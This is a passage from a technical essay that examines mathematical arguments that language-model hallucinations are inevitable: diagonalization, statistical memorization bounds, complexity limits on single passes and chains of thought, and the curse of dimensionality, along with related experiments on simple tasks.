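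But *P* must contain the whole model or be able to call it, and a copy of a large model is far too long to fit in that model's own prompt. The construction also produces no false claim if the model replies "I don't know". And few users have a reason to send such a prompt.

### Experiments on lists, orders and characters

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested five models on simple tasks: Llama 2 and Llama 3, both with 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5, and two versions of GPT-4.

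In one task, a model had to list all strings of a given length made from the letters a and b, or from a, b and c. Each model had three attempts and passed if any list was complete and correct, even with repetitions. The instructions forbade answering with a script. The table gives the greatest length at which each model passed. The tests went up to length 7 for two letters and length 5 for three.

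| Model | Letters a, b | Letters a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 6 | 5 |

GPT-4 Turbo's result for three letters is doubtful, because it failed the same task with x, y and z.

The paper predicts failure because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so any model limited to polynomial time must fail at some length. This doesn't explain why every model failed at length 7, where the full answer has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, and easily fits in the models' working space. The paper also describes the models as "equally poor" regardless of size, though its own results range from lists of four strings to lists of 64.

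*PEA* (2025) describes a similar test, in which models had to list every permutation of up to seven random strings. Seven strings have 5,040 permutations. A model's score was the share of the full list it returned. The paper points out that a program that generates such a list stays short even when the list becomes very long.

Another task in the Singapore experiments was about ordering and accompanied a variant of Theorem 3 in which the ground truth is an ordering of all strings. After a model has seen every comparison among the strings so far, the proof defines the order of two new strings to be the opposite of what the model answers. The model can't do better than guess, since nothing in its training data concerns the new strings.

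The actual test used the ordinary order of binary numbers, disguised by writing b for 0, a for 1 and "$" for "less than". Models received examples of the order for numbers up to 8 or 16, then judged ten statements per case. To pass a case, a model had to get all ten right in at least one of three runs. If a case involved strings that weren't in the examples, answering "unknown" every time also counted as a pass. All five models failed every case. They often didn't apply the rule that if *x* comes before *y* and *y* before *z*, then *x* comes before *z*. These failures are not evidence for the theorem, though, because the order of binary numbers was not constructed to contradict a model's answers.

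The last task was to return the first, second or fifth character of a string, which the paper classes as a task that some models can learn without error. All five models found the first character in strings of up to 1,024 characters, but all of them failed to find the fifth in strings of 256 characters or more. So the models failed at this task as well as at those that the theory classes as hallucination-prone. The authors acknowledge that their theory does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities.

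Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these tasks with current models, but related tests show that models still make errors on simple, exact tasks. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that all the models it tested copy strings that use only two different symbols less accurately as the strings get longer, and do especially badly when the strings have many repeated parts. Copying is easily computable, and the paper suggests that models may have learned a makeshift rule that works only for certain lengths.

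Predicting what a program will print is another task of this kind. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning setting on high was right on 93.0% of short cases and 77.0% of long ones. With reasoning off, it was right on 46.2% and 32.9% of the cases it completed. A theorem that applies equally to all computable models can't explain such a large difference between two settings of one model.

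### The reply: errors can be made rare

Xu and colleagues leave open how to quantify the risk of hallucination and suggest that probabilistic methods might help. Atsushi Suzuki, Yulan He, Feng Tian and Zhongyuan Wang take up this question in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

They replace the single correct output for each prompt with a set of one or more acceptable strings. This allows for different wordings and for honest answers to unanswerable questions. For example, a model can acceptably reply that the continuum hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of set theory.

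Before arguing that the errors can be rare, they strengthen the diagonal result by proving that there is a single ground truth on which *every* computable model is wrong about infinitely many prompts. Each model is a program, and programs are finite texts, so all the models fit on one infinite list, and the construction from Theorem 2 applies to it. No program can produce this list, because no program can tell in general which programs always stop, but the proof only needs the list to exist. The resulting ground truth is not computable, because otherwise a program that computes it would be on the list and make no errors.

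So there is a possible world that defeats all models at once. Whether ours is like that is unknown, and Suzuki and colleagues do not assume that the real ground truth is computable. They ask instead about a model's error rate, which they call the hallucination probability, and count an answer as wrong if it is not acceptable. Their main theorem can be put as follows:

*There is a training procedure that works for every ground truth and every distribution of prompts. With enough training data, it makes the error rate smaller than any chosen positive number, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.*

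The probability at the end comes from the random selection of training examples. The theorem assumes that the training prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that every training answer is acceptable. (According to the paper, it is essentially enough for the most frequent answer to each prompt to be acceptable.) The theorem makes no assumption about grammar, meaning or the subject of the questions.

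To know in advance how many examples are enough, we also need a guaranteed minimum for the share of prompts up to each length, such as that at least 99% of prompts have no more than 200 tokens. These minimums must approach 100% as the length grows. Without them, some finite amount of data is still enough for each distribution, but no single amount is enough for all distributions.

### The proof by memorization

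The training procedure in the proof stores each training prompt with its answer, repeats that answer if the prompt comes up again, and returns an empty string for any other prompt. Suppose we want an error rate below ε.

1. Choose a length *n* such that longer prompts make up less than ε/2 of the traffic. This is always possible, because every prompt has a finite length.
2. Count the prompts of length *n* or less. There are finitely many, say *k*.
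3. Set aside the rarest of these prompts, as many as possible while their combined probability stays below ε/2. Each of the remaining prompts then has a probability of at least ε/(2*k*).
4. Collect *m* training examples. The probability that a particular remaining prompt is missing from them is at most (1 − ε/(2*k*))^*m*, which is less than *e*^(−*m*ε/(2*k*)).
5. There are at most *k* remaining prompts, so the probability that any of them is missing is less than *k* × *e*^(−*m*ε/(2*k*)). This becomes as small as we like when *m* grows.

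If none of the remaining prompts is missing, the memorizer can fail only on long prompts and the rare ones we set aside, which together make up less than ε of the traffic.

The proof works for any ground truth, including the uncomputable one that diagonalization constructs, on which every model is wrong infinitely often. Diagonalization therefore cannot imply a minimum error rate above zero, because even on that ground truth a memorizer can achieve an error rate below any proposed minimum.

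The memorizer also never outputs a false claim if its training data are correct. It returns either an acceptable answer or nothing. An empty reply is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense, but the formal definition counts it as one unless it is on the list of acceptable outputs.

### Infinitely many errors, but almost never

The earlier example with numbered prompts showed that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Prompt lengths give a more concrete case. Suppose that a model answers every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens correctly and every longer prompt wrongly. There are infinitely many longer prompts. Suppose also that the lengths of users' prompts follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 50 tokens, which means that after each token there is a 1 in 50 chance that the prompt ends. The probability that a prompt has more than 1,000 tokens is then

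(1 − 1/50)^1000 ≈ 0.0000000017,

or about 1.7 in a billion. A service with a million prompts a day would see one such error roughly every 19 months.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. With a mean of 500 tokens instead of 50, about 13.5% of prompts would be too long for the model. Real prompt lengths probably don't follow a geometric distribution, since people paste whole documents into chatbots.

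Suzuki and colleagues compare this with data compression. Take 1,000 tosses of a biased coin that lands heads one time in ten. There are 2^1000 possible sequences, but most are extremely unlikely. A 550-bit code can cover more than 99% of the sequences that actually occur, although it has room for only one in 2^450 of the possible ones. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem generalizes this, and engineers accept the small risk of failure. Suzuki and colleagues grant that whether such a risk is acceptable for a language model depends on the field. An error rate doesn't measure the harm an error does, and one wrong drug dose may matter more than a thousand wrong film titles.

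### How much data, and from where

The memorizer needs an enormous amount of data. Suppose prompts use only 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and fewer than 1% have more than five characters. There are about 14.9 million possible prompts of up to five characters. For an error rate below 2% with 99% confidence, the bound in the proof requires about 31 billion examples. With ten characters instead of five, it requires about 8 × 10^17. This growth with length is a form of the curse of dimensionality.

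Suzuki and colleagues prove that no training procedure can avoid errors in the worst case. For any procedure and any fixed number of examples *m*, some ground truth and distribution of prompts give an expected error rate of at least 1/2. Suppose each of 2*m* prompts is equally likely. The examples cover at most half of them, and the answers to the rest could be anything. Whatever the model guesses for those, some ground truth makes nearly all of the guesses wrong. If only two answers are possible, half of these guesses may be right by chance, and the bound falls to 1/4.

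Unlike the diagonal argument, this result gives an error floor, for a fixed amount of data and a worst-case ground truth. The floor comes from the assumption that the answer to one prompt carries no information about the answer to another. It doesn't depend on undecidability, because the ground truth here is a finite table. The paper says that practical models probably don't need such vast amounts of data. It concludes that a useful theory must rely on the actual properties of natural language, but adds that assumptions that are both realistic and mathematically convenient are hard to find.

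They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm rather than an "innate" limit from diagonalization. In a talk about the paper, Suzuki concluded that "we should simply continue to improve" both. The conclusion about diagonalization seems right. But a shortage of data can be as permanent as a theoretical limit if no one can collect the missing data, so the result gives little reason to expect further improvement to make errors negligible.

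The other main objection to this reply is that users may not send the kind of prompts that the model saw in training. Suzuki and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in training, the error rate can be at most ten times as high. But if users start to send prompts that never occurred in training, a low error rate on the old prompts does not guarantee a low rate on the new ones. In the example with prompt lengths, the error rate would rise from 1.7 in a billion to 100% for a customer who uses the model only to summarize long reports.

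Bowen Xu bases his own argument for inevitability on this point. He agrees that hallucination can be largely reduced while the future resembles the training data, but in an "open world" past experience may not apply. He gives the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time each day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered. He also rejects constant abstention as a solution, because a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it was never given the answer.

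Such examples show that a model has no guarantee of being right about new cases. Bowen Xu infers the stronger claim that errors are inevitable. But a model that has learned the correct rule for multiplication will multiply the next pair of numbers correctly, even though its training examples don't guarantee that the rule will hold for them.

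## Real models as finite machines, and limits on their computing time

Undecidability and diagonalization need infinitely many prompts, but a deployed model can receive only finitely many. Its developers have fixed the parameters, its context window (the text it can take in at once) holds a limited number of tokens, and the software cuts answers off at a maximum length. A finite table could therefore list everything the model might do, and a program can settle any question about a finite table by checking every entry. If so, the halting problem and Rice's theorem don't apply to real chatbots.

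### Checking every prompt

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a finite Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. The state is the text in the window. Each new token moves the chain to its next state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. With *T* possible tokens and a window of *K* tokens, there are about *T*^*K* states.

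Suppose no model accepts more than 1,000 tokens. Then a program can decide whether any given model ever hallucinates, by running the model on every possible prompt and comparing each answer with a list of the correct ones. The list is finite, so a program containing it exists, even if nobody could write that program. The earlier proof with the step-counting program fails because the program under test might halt only after a million steps, and then no prompt is long enough to trigger the false answer.

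But nobody could finish this check. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000^1000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10^107 of them by now. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9,632 non-zero entries in the chain's table of probabilities, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training data.

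Most of these prompts are gibberish, and an examiner could skip them. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of sensible contexts as roughly *T* × *b*^(*K*−1), where *b* is the number of words that can plausibly come next. If *b* is only 10, about 5 × 10^1,003 prompts remain.

### Hardness in place of undecidability

An examiner can sometimes verify a program without trying every prompt, as a programmer could by reading the code of the program with fifty capitals and a routine for sums. The important question is whether any one method is fast for every finite model. Complexity theorists have analogues of Rice's theorem for this question, with "computationally hard" in place of "undecidable".

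One analogue concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn a fixed number of input bits into one output bit. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, credit it to Borchert and Stephan, who proved:

*Let A be a set of whole numbers that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Then it is UP-hard to decide whether the number of inputs on which a given circuit outputs 1 belongs to A.*

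UP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" case has exactly one certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and "no" cases have none. A property is UP-hard if a polynomial-time test for it would give a polynomial-time solution to every problem in UP. Hemaspaandra and Rothe strengthened the theorem to cover problems whose "yes" cases have up to some fixed number of certificates.

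Suppose a circuit outputs 1 exactly when a model's answer to the input prompt is false. The model never hallucinates if the number of such inputs is zero, so *A* contains only 0. A polynomial-time test for this *A* that works on all circuits would prove that P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists think that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

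Similar results exist for transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given transformer encoder, which accepts or rejects a text rather than continuing it, accepts any input at all. This question is undecidable for a class of idealized encoders when inputs can be any length. When the length is limited, it is decidable but NP-complete, or even harder if the limit is written in binary, since a few binary digits can represent a very large limit. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with fixed numerical precision, as is the question of whether two such transformers always agree. The memory a general test needs can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the transformer.

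Real models are finite, so undecidability in the strict sense doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't make certification practical. Like Rice's theorem, these results are about testing arbitrary machines, and they don't imply that any particular model hallucinates. They also concern exact answers, and an estimate can take much less work. An examiner who grades a chatbot's answers to 10,000 prompts drawn at random from its traffic can estimate its error rate to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many prompts are possible.

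### Networks with unlimited memory

Full undecidability returns if we idealize the network. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry information forward in an internal memory. The idealized network in the proof has infinitely many registers, each able to hold a whole number of any size. It calculates with exact fractions and may run forever.

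The idealized network also has the instructions of an abacus machine, which can set a register to zero, add or subtract one, jump to another instruction, and halt. These instructions are enough to compute every computable function without a neural network. The proof uses them to imitate Turing machines, so the undecidability comes from the general computer inside the definition and doesn't depend on the network's own operations. Dantsin and Wolpert say that their theorem doesn't rule out tests for restricted classes of networks.

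Software can also build a general computer around an ordinary transformer. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, take a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision and ask what the whole system can compute on inputs of any length. They find that it depends on what the software does with text that doesn't fit in the window:

- If the software replaces older text with a short summary, the system has a fixed amount of memory. It can't check palindromes or binary sums of every length.
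- If the software keeps the text in a queue, dropping the first token and adding the new one at the end, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the input.
- If the model can read and write an unlimited external memory, the system can compute every computable function.
- If the software can run Python programs, the system is equally powerful whatever the model does.

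With the queue, it's still decidable whether the system will stop on a given input. A queue of *n* tokens has finitely many possible contents, and once the same contents recur, the system is in a loop. With unlimited external memory, the question becomes undecidable. Real disks are finite, so the enumeration argument could apply to these systems too, with even larger numbers.

### The cost of one pass

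*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that hallucination is unavoidable because even a finite machine has limited computing time. Varin Sikka was at Stanford University, and his father Vishal, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, was at Vianai Systems. The paper attracted wide attention in January 2026, after a feature in Wired. The news site Futurism repeated Vishal Sikka's statement about language models, "There is no way they can be reliable," and noted that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

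The argument starts from the number of operations in a single pass, the run of the network that produces one token. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention compares each of the *N* tokens in the text, represented as a list of *d* numbers, with the others. This takes on the order of *N*² × *d* operations, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka report that a small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the topic is renewable energy or a puzzle about squares. They conclude that a model can't correctly carry out any task that needs more than *N*² × *d* steps.

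That figure is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or two for each of the model's 3.2 billion parameters. For a prompt this short, *N*² × *d* is less than a million, so almost all of the operations come from parts of the calculation that the formula leaves out.

For the claim that harder tasks exist, they use the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. In modern terms:

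*If t₂ grows sufficiently faster than t₁, there is a yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in about t₂(n) steps on inputs of length n, but that no program can solve in about t₁(n) steps.*

For Turing machines with several tapes, it is enough that *t*₂(*n*) outgrows *t*₁(*n*) × log *t*₁(*n*). The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument. A program *D* receives the text of a program *P*, plus any amount of filler to make the input longer. *D* runs *P* on this input for *t*₂(*n*) steps. If *P* answers in time, *D* gives the opposite answer, and otherwise *D* answers "no". If *P* needs only about *t*₁(*n*) steps, it finishes within the limit once the filler is long enough, so *D* and *P* give different answers on that input. Therefore no such program can solve the problem that *D* solves, although *D* always stops.

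Sikka and Sikka derive their main theorem from this. If a prompt of length *N* contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, with *n* smaller than *N*, then a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

The conclusion is much stronger than the hierarchy theorem allows. The theorem shows that some problems are out of reach, but not which ones. As with the halting problem, a program that can't solve the whole problem may still be right about a particular case. Sikka and Sikka recognize that a model may answer correctly by accident, but they count even that correct answer as a hallucination. A model can also avoid making a false claim by replying "I can't do this calculation".

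The threshold in their theorem is also wrong by their own formula. Since *n* is smaller than *N*, *n*³ is smaller than *N*² × *n*, so it can't exceed *N*² × *d* unless *n* is larger than *d*, and *d* is usually in the thousands.

### Strings, matrices and travelling salespeople

One of the tasks Sikka and Sikka use to illustrate their claim is listing every string of length *k* that can be made from *n* tokens. There are *n*^*k* such strings, so for large *k* no model, person or computer can write them all. They also say that a model can't correctly count the strings, but counting is much easier, because the answer is *n*^*k*. For two tokens and length 10, it is 1,024.

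Another task is to multiply two matrices, which here are tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. The two tables contain 2*n*² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has a length *N* of at least 2*n*² tokens, and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴. By Sikka and Sikka's formula, a single pass therefore has more than enough operations for the schoolbook method. Volker Strassen published a faster method in 1969 that needs only about *n*^2.81 operations.

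They then argue that one agent generally can't check another's work on such tasks, because checking a task of complexity *n*³ would take at least that long. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a random list *x* of zeros and ones and compare *A* × (*B* × *x*) with *C* × *x*, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so testing twenty random lists reduces the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million.

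The paper's main example of checking is the travelling salesperson problem, in which an agent has to confirm that a proposed round trip is the shortest. The paper requires the checker to compare every possible trip, about 10^17 for 20 cities, and rules out shortcuts such as bounds, so it assumes the long computing time from the start. A method from 1962 finds the shortest trip through 20 cities in roughly 420 million steps by storing the best partial trips and reusing them. Researchers have also proved that a walking tour of British pubs, with far more stops, is the shortest possible.

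Checking an answer is sometimes as hard as solving the problem. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", anyone who can always tell whether "yes" is correct has solved the problem. By the hierarchy theorem, for any given time limit, some problems of this kind can't be solved within it. So Sikka and Sikka are right that a time-limited model can't reliably check the results of some tasks, but they haven't shown that checking fails in general.

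### What a chain of thought adds

The more basic mistake is to treat the computation for one token as the computation for the whole answer. In yonkeltron's forum thread on *Hallucination Stations*, a commenter called hwayne compares this to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. A model makes one pass for every token it writes, and it can use its earlier tokens in later passes. If it writes intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought), it does more computation.

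Chains of thought matter most for tasks in which one step depends on another. A pass performs billions of operations, but most of them run in parallel, and the number of layers limits how many can run in sequence. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that transformers with any fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems in a single pass, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different (L and NL) are the same. One such problem is working out a circuit's output from its inputs. This takes about one step per gate, well within *N*² × *d*, so the number of operations is a poor measure of what a pass can do. With a chain of thought, a model can write down each gate's value in turn and use it to work out later ones.

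Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates a transformer's power to the number of tokens it writes before answering. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey this and related work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The table gives the main results for a prompt of length *n*.

| Tokens before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
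|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with very little memory (proportional to log *n*) |
| About *n* | All those solvable with a fixed amount of memory, and some others |
| Any power of *n* | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | All those that a program can solve |

Sikka and Sikka consider reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and give two reasons to doubt that the extra tokens help. The first is that each step still uses the same basic operation, which may be too weak for the computation that step requires. But a program can always divide a long computation into small steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a chain of thought of length proportional to *t* can simulate any Turing machine that runs for *t* steps, as long as *t* is at least the length of the prompt.

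Their second reason is that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is correct for some tasks. They cite work by Apple researchers on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of *k* disks takes at least 2^*k* − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and thirty take over a billion, which is too many to write out within any practical token budget.

The hierarchy theorem itself implies that longer chains add power. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) write CoT(*t*) for the problems that transformers can solve with about *t* reasoning tokens, and TIME(*t*) for those that Turing machines can solve in about *t* steps. Known results give

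CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*³) ⊆ CoT(*t*³) ⊆ TIME(*t*⁹) ⊆ CoT(*t*⁹),

where ⊆ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left. If CoT(*t*) and CoT(*t*⁹) were the same, all the classes in between would be the same too. But TIME(*t*³) and TIME(*t*⁹) differ by the hierarchy theorem, so *t*⁹ tokens solve some problems that *t* tokens can't.

Le and colleagues then reduce the exponent from 9 to any number above 1 by adding filler to the input, which makes the same number of reasoning tokens smaller relative to the input's length. For example, some problems need more than *n* tokens but no more than *n*^1.01. The result also implies that every fixed token budget leaves some problems unsolved, just as a time limit does for any computer. This is the sound part of Sikka and Sikka's argument.

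These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly set aside what a transformer can learn. The proofs also assume that a transformer can look back at the whole prompt and chain of thought, however long, and that its numerical precision grows with their length. Cui and colleagues object that such proofs describe a family of ever-larger models rather than one deployed model. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision fixed, but its context window must still grow to match the memory the task requires. Reasoning within a real window can still help a great deal, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol predicted what programs print.

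Sikka and Sikka limit their claim to individual models, writing that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". But if two models can do more because they make more passes, then one model can do more by running longer. Vishal Sikka told Wired that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". An agent is a model with such components, including a loop that calls it repeatedly and often tools that run programs, so this concession contradicts the part of their theorem that covers agents.

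## The curse of dimensionality and sparse training data

A model with unlimited computing time would still have to learn from a finite number of examples. The second family of arguments starts from this shortage, and its basic version goes as follows:

1. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.
2. Training data contain only a tiny share of these texts.
3. Most texts that a model might read or write are therefore far from any example.
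4. Far from its examples, a model has to guess.
5. Some of the guesses are wrong.

The curse-of-dimensionality argument concerns ordinary questions and real training sets, and doesn't need infinitely many prompts or programs that refer to themselves. If it worked, it could explain the everyday errors that diagonalization leaves unexplained. The counting is correct, but the argument is weak where it claims that a model must guess when a prompt is far from its training examples.

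### Counting texts

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens, which is roughly 15 English words. Suppose a current corpus has 10^14 tokens, two hundred times as many as GPT-3's training data. At most one 20-token string starts at each token, so the corpus contains at most 10^14 of them. That is at most one in 10^80 of the possible strings, and 10^80 is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

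Most of the 10^94 strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't change the conclusion. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because readers can guess so much from context. Twenty tokens are about 80 characters, so there are something like 2^80, or 10^24, plausible strings, which is still ten billion times as many as the corpus can contain.

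The mathematician Richard Bellman met the same kind of growth in the 1950s while studying how to plan a sequence of decisions. The obvious method is to calculate the result of every possible plan and pick the best. Bellman (1954) called the obstacle to this method the "price of excessive dimensionality". *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) traces its title phrase to the preface of a 1956 technical report, where Bellman grouped several such difficulties under that heading.

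Bellman originally used the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to argue against searching without using the structure of the problem. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis* (Donoho, 2000), he pointed out that a grid with ten steps per axis has 10^20 points in twenty dimensions. He concluded that planners should use dynamic programming instead of trying every point. Dynamic programming solves small parts of a problem and reuses the results, as the fast method for the travelling salesperson problem does.

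Examples also become less useful as the number of dimensions grows. A circle that just fits inside a square fills 79% of it, and a ball that just fits inside a cube fills 52%. In ten dimensions, the ball fills about 0.25% of the cube. If an example in the centre were informative about everything within half a side length, it would cover most of the square but almost none of the ten-dimensional cube. Ellis shows that evenly spread data also collect near the cube's surface. In ten dimensions, half of the data lie outside a central cube whose sides are 93% as long as those of the whole cube.

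### How many examples a smooth function needs

Statisticians have turned this intuition into a theorem about smooth functions. A learner wants to estimate an unknown function *f* of *d* variables from *n* examples, each of which gives the value of *f* at a random point plus some random noise. The learner knows only that *f* has *s* derivatives of limited size, where a larger *s* means a smoother function. The best achievable rate comes from Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, published in 1982. For squared error, it is:

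*With the best possible method, the squared error on the hardest such function falls in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)).*

A simplified argument for *s* = 1 shows why the error can't fall faster:

1. Divide the *d*-dimensional cube into cells with sides of length *h*. There are 1/*h*^*d* cells.
2. In each cell, give *f* either a bump of height *h* or a dip of depth *h*. The slopes stay moderate, so *f* can have any pattern of bumps and dips.
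3. To tell a bump from a dip, the learner has to average out the noise. If the noise has a typical size of 1, this takes about 1/*h*² examples in that cell. Examples in other cells don't help.
4. The learner therefore needs about 1/*h*^(*d*+2) examples in total. With far fewer, it misjudges many cells, and its squared error is about *h*².

Ignoring constant factors, the learner can get the squared error down to 0.01 with *h* = 0.1 and 100 examples in each cell. With two variables, there are 100 cells, so 10,000 examples are enough. With 20 variables, there are 10^20 cells, as many as the points on Bellman's grid, and the learner needs 10^22 examples. A corpus of 10^14 tokens would be too small by a factor of 100 million, even if every token counted as an example. Donoho gives the corresponding lower bound for functions of limited slope, and adds that it holds for any number of examples, not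 only in the limit of very large samples.

Smoothness matters as much as dimension. The table shows roughly how many examples bring the squared error down to 0.01, again without constant factors.

| | 2 variables | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 derivative | 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^22 |
| 10 derivatives | 160 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A function of 20 variables with ten derivatives needs no more examples than a function of two variables with one derivative.

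Language models estimate probabilities rather than a single numerical function, but the same curse applies. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had already found an analogous result for estimating a probability density. It is harder to say what "smooth" means for text. Changing "Australia" to "Austria" in a question about capitals removes two letters and changes the answer from Canberra to Vienna. Inserting "not" can turn a true sentence into a false one. A model that represents words as lists of numbers may place "Australia" and "Austria" far apart, which would make the function smoother. Whether it does so depends on the representation it has learned, which the theorem does not cover.

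It also describes a worst case. For any method, there is some smooth function on which it does this badly. The function in the argument above has a bump or a dip in every cell, with no pattern from one cell to the next. The lower bound that Suzuki and colleagues proved for a fixed amount of data relies on a similar worst case. Much of language has such patterns, since people can understand sentences they have never heard before.

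### Gaps between regions of data

Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, gives a version of the argument that relies less on a worst case. He focuses mainly on scientific models, such as those that predict protein shapes or the weather. Many of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a structured output remains. He thinks the inevitability arguments about language models don't apply directly to these systems, so he adapts their ideas.

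In one argument, Rathkopf compares the number of possible outputs with the amount of training data. There are about 10^130 possible sequences of 100 amino acids, and about 10^86,000,000 possible 12-megapixel images. A protein model may learn from only a few hundred thousand examples, which it compresses into a relatively small set of parameters. It will therefore produce many outputs in regions where the data give little guidance, and Rathkopf concludes that hallucination is inevitable there.

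The other argument is geometric: real data often lie in separate thin regions of a much larger space. A generative model tends to connect these regions smoothly, so it sometimes produces an output from the gap between them. Rathkopf describes experiments by Aithal and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on points from eight well-separated clusters. A diffusion model learns which way to move a noisy point to make it more like the data. This direction should change abruptly midway between two clusters, but neural networks tend to learn a gradual change, so some points end up in the empty space. A rough analogue would be a photograph that is half cat and half dog.

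Rathkopf also explains why such errors can be hard to notice. Patterns among neighbouring elements recur often and are easy to learn, while noise tends to obscure connections between distant ones. The outputs are therefore often "locally plausible but globally flawed". Every fragment of a predicted protein may be chemically sound although the whole would be unstable. In the same way, he notes, a language model can write coherent paragraphs that don't add up to a coherent argument. (Whether errors also multiply as a text gets longer is a separate question.)

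He concludes that even a massive increase in training data won't remove these hallucinations. The counts partly support this conclusion. If the corpus of 10^14 tokens grew a thousandfold, it would contain one in 10^77 possible 20-token strings instead of one in 10^80. More points from the same eight clusters would also leave the gaps between them empty.

But the share of possible texts that appears in the training data is a poor predictor of how many errors a model makes. The memorizing procedure of Suzuki and colleagues can reach any error rate above zero, however small, while storing a negligible share of all possible prompts. A model can also make fewer errors without new data, for example by reasoning in steps before it answers.

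A large sample with nothing between two clusters is good evidence that the gap is empty, so these gaps are not really a shortage of data, and a network that could represent a sharper boundary might learn it. Aithal and colleagues also removed 95% of the hallucinated samples after generation, while keeping the great majority of the good ones, by discarding outputs that the model treated as improbable. Rathkopf objects that this filter would be risky in science, where an output between known regions may be a discovery rather than an error. The objection seems right, but it also weakens the inference from "outside the data" to "hallucination", since a correct sum that nobody has ever written down is outside the data too.

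Rathkopf accepts that generative models will keep hallucinating, but argues that scientists can still draw reliable conclusions from a workflow that filters or qualifies the models' outputs. His main example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts molecular structures and sometimes invents a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its developers reduced these errors by adding training examples in which such stretches appear as loose loops. The system also ranks its candidate structures and gives each part of the top-ranked one a confidence score. Low scores identified regions with no stable shape in proteins that were not in the training data. Rathkopf warns that this approach works only where scientists already know enough about the subject to build such checks.

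### Points outside the training data

A different result seems to show that models rarely stay within their training data. The convex hull of a set of points in the plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points. Many researchers say that a model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point falls outside. They commonly assume that extrapolation is harder.

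*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training points. It starts from a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point is very likely to be inside the hull if there are many more than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points, and very unlikely to be if there are far fewer. This threshold is about 11 trillion points in 100 dimensions, and about 10^115 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image.

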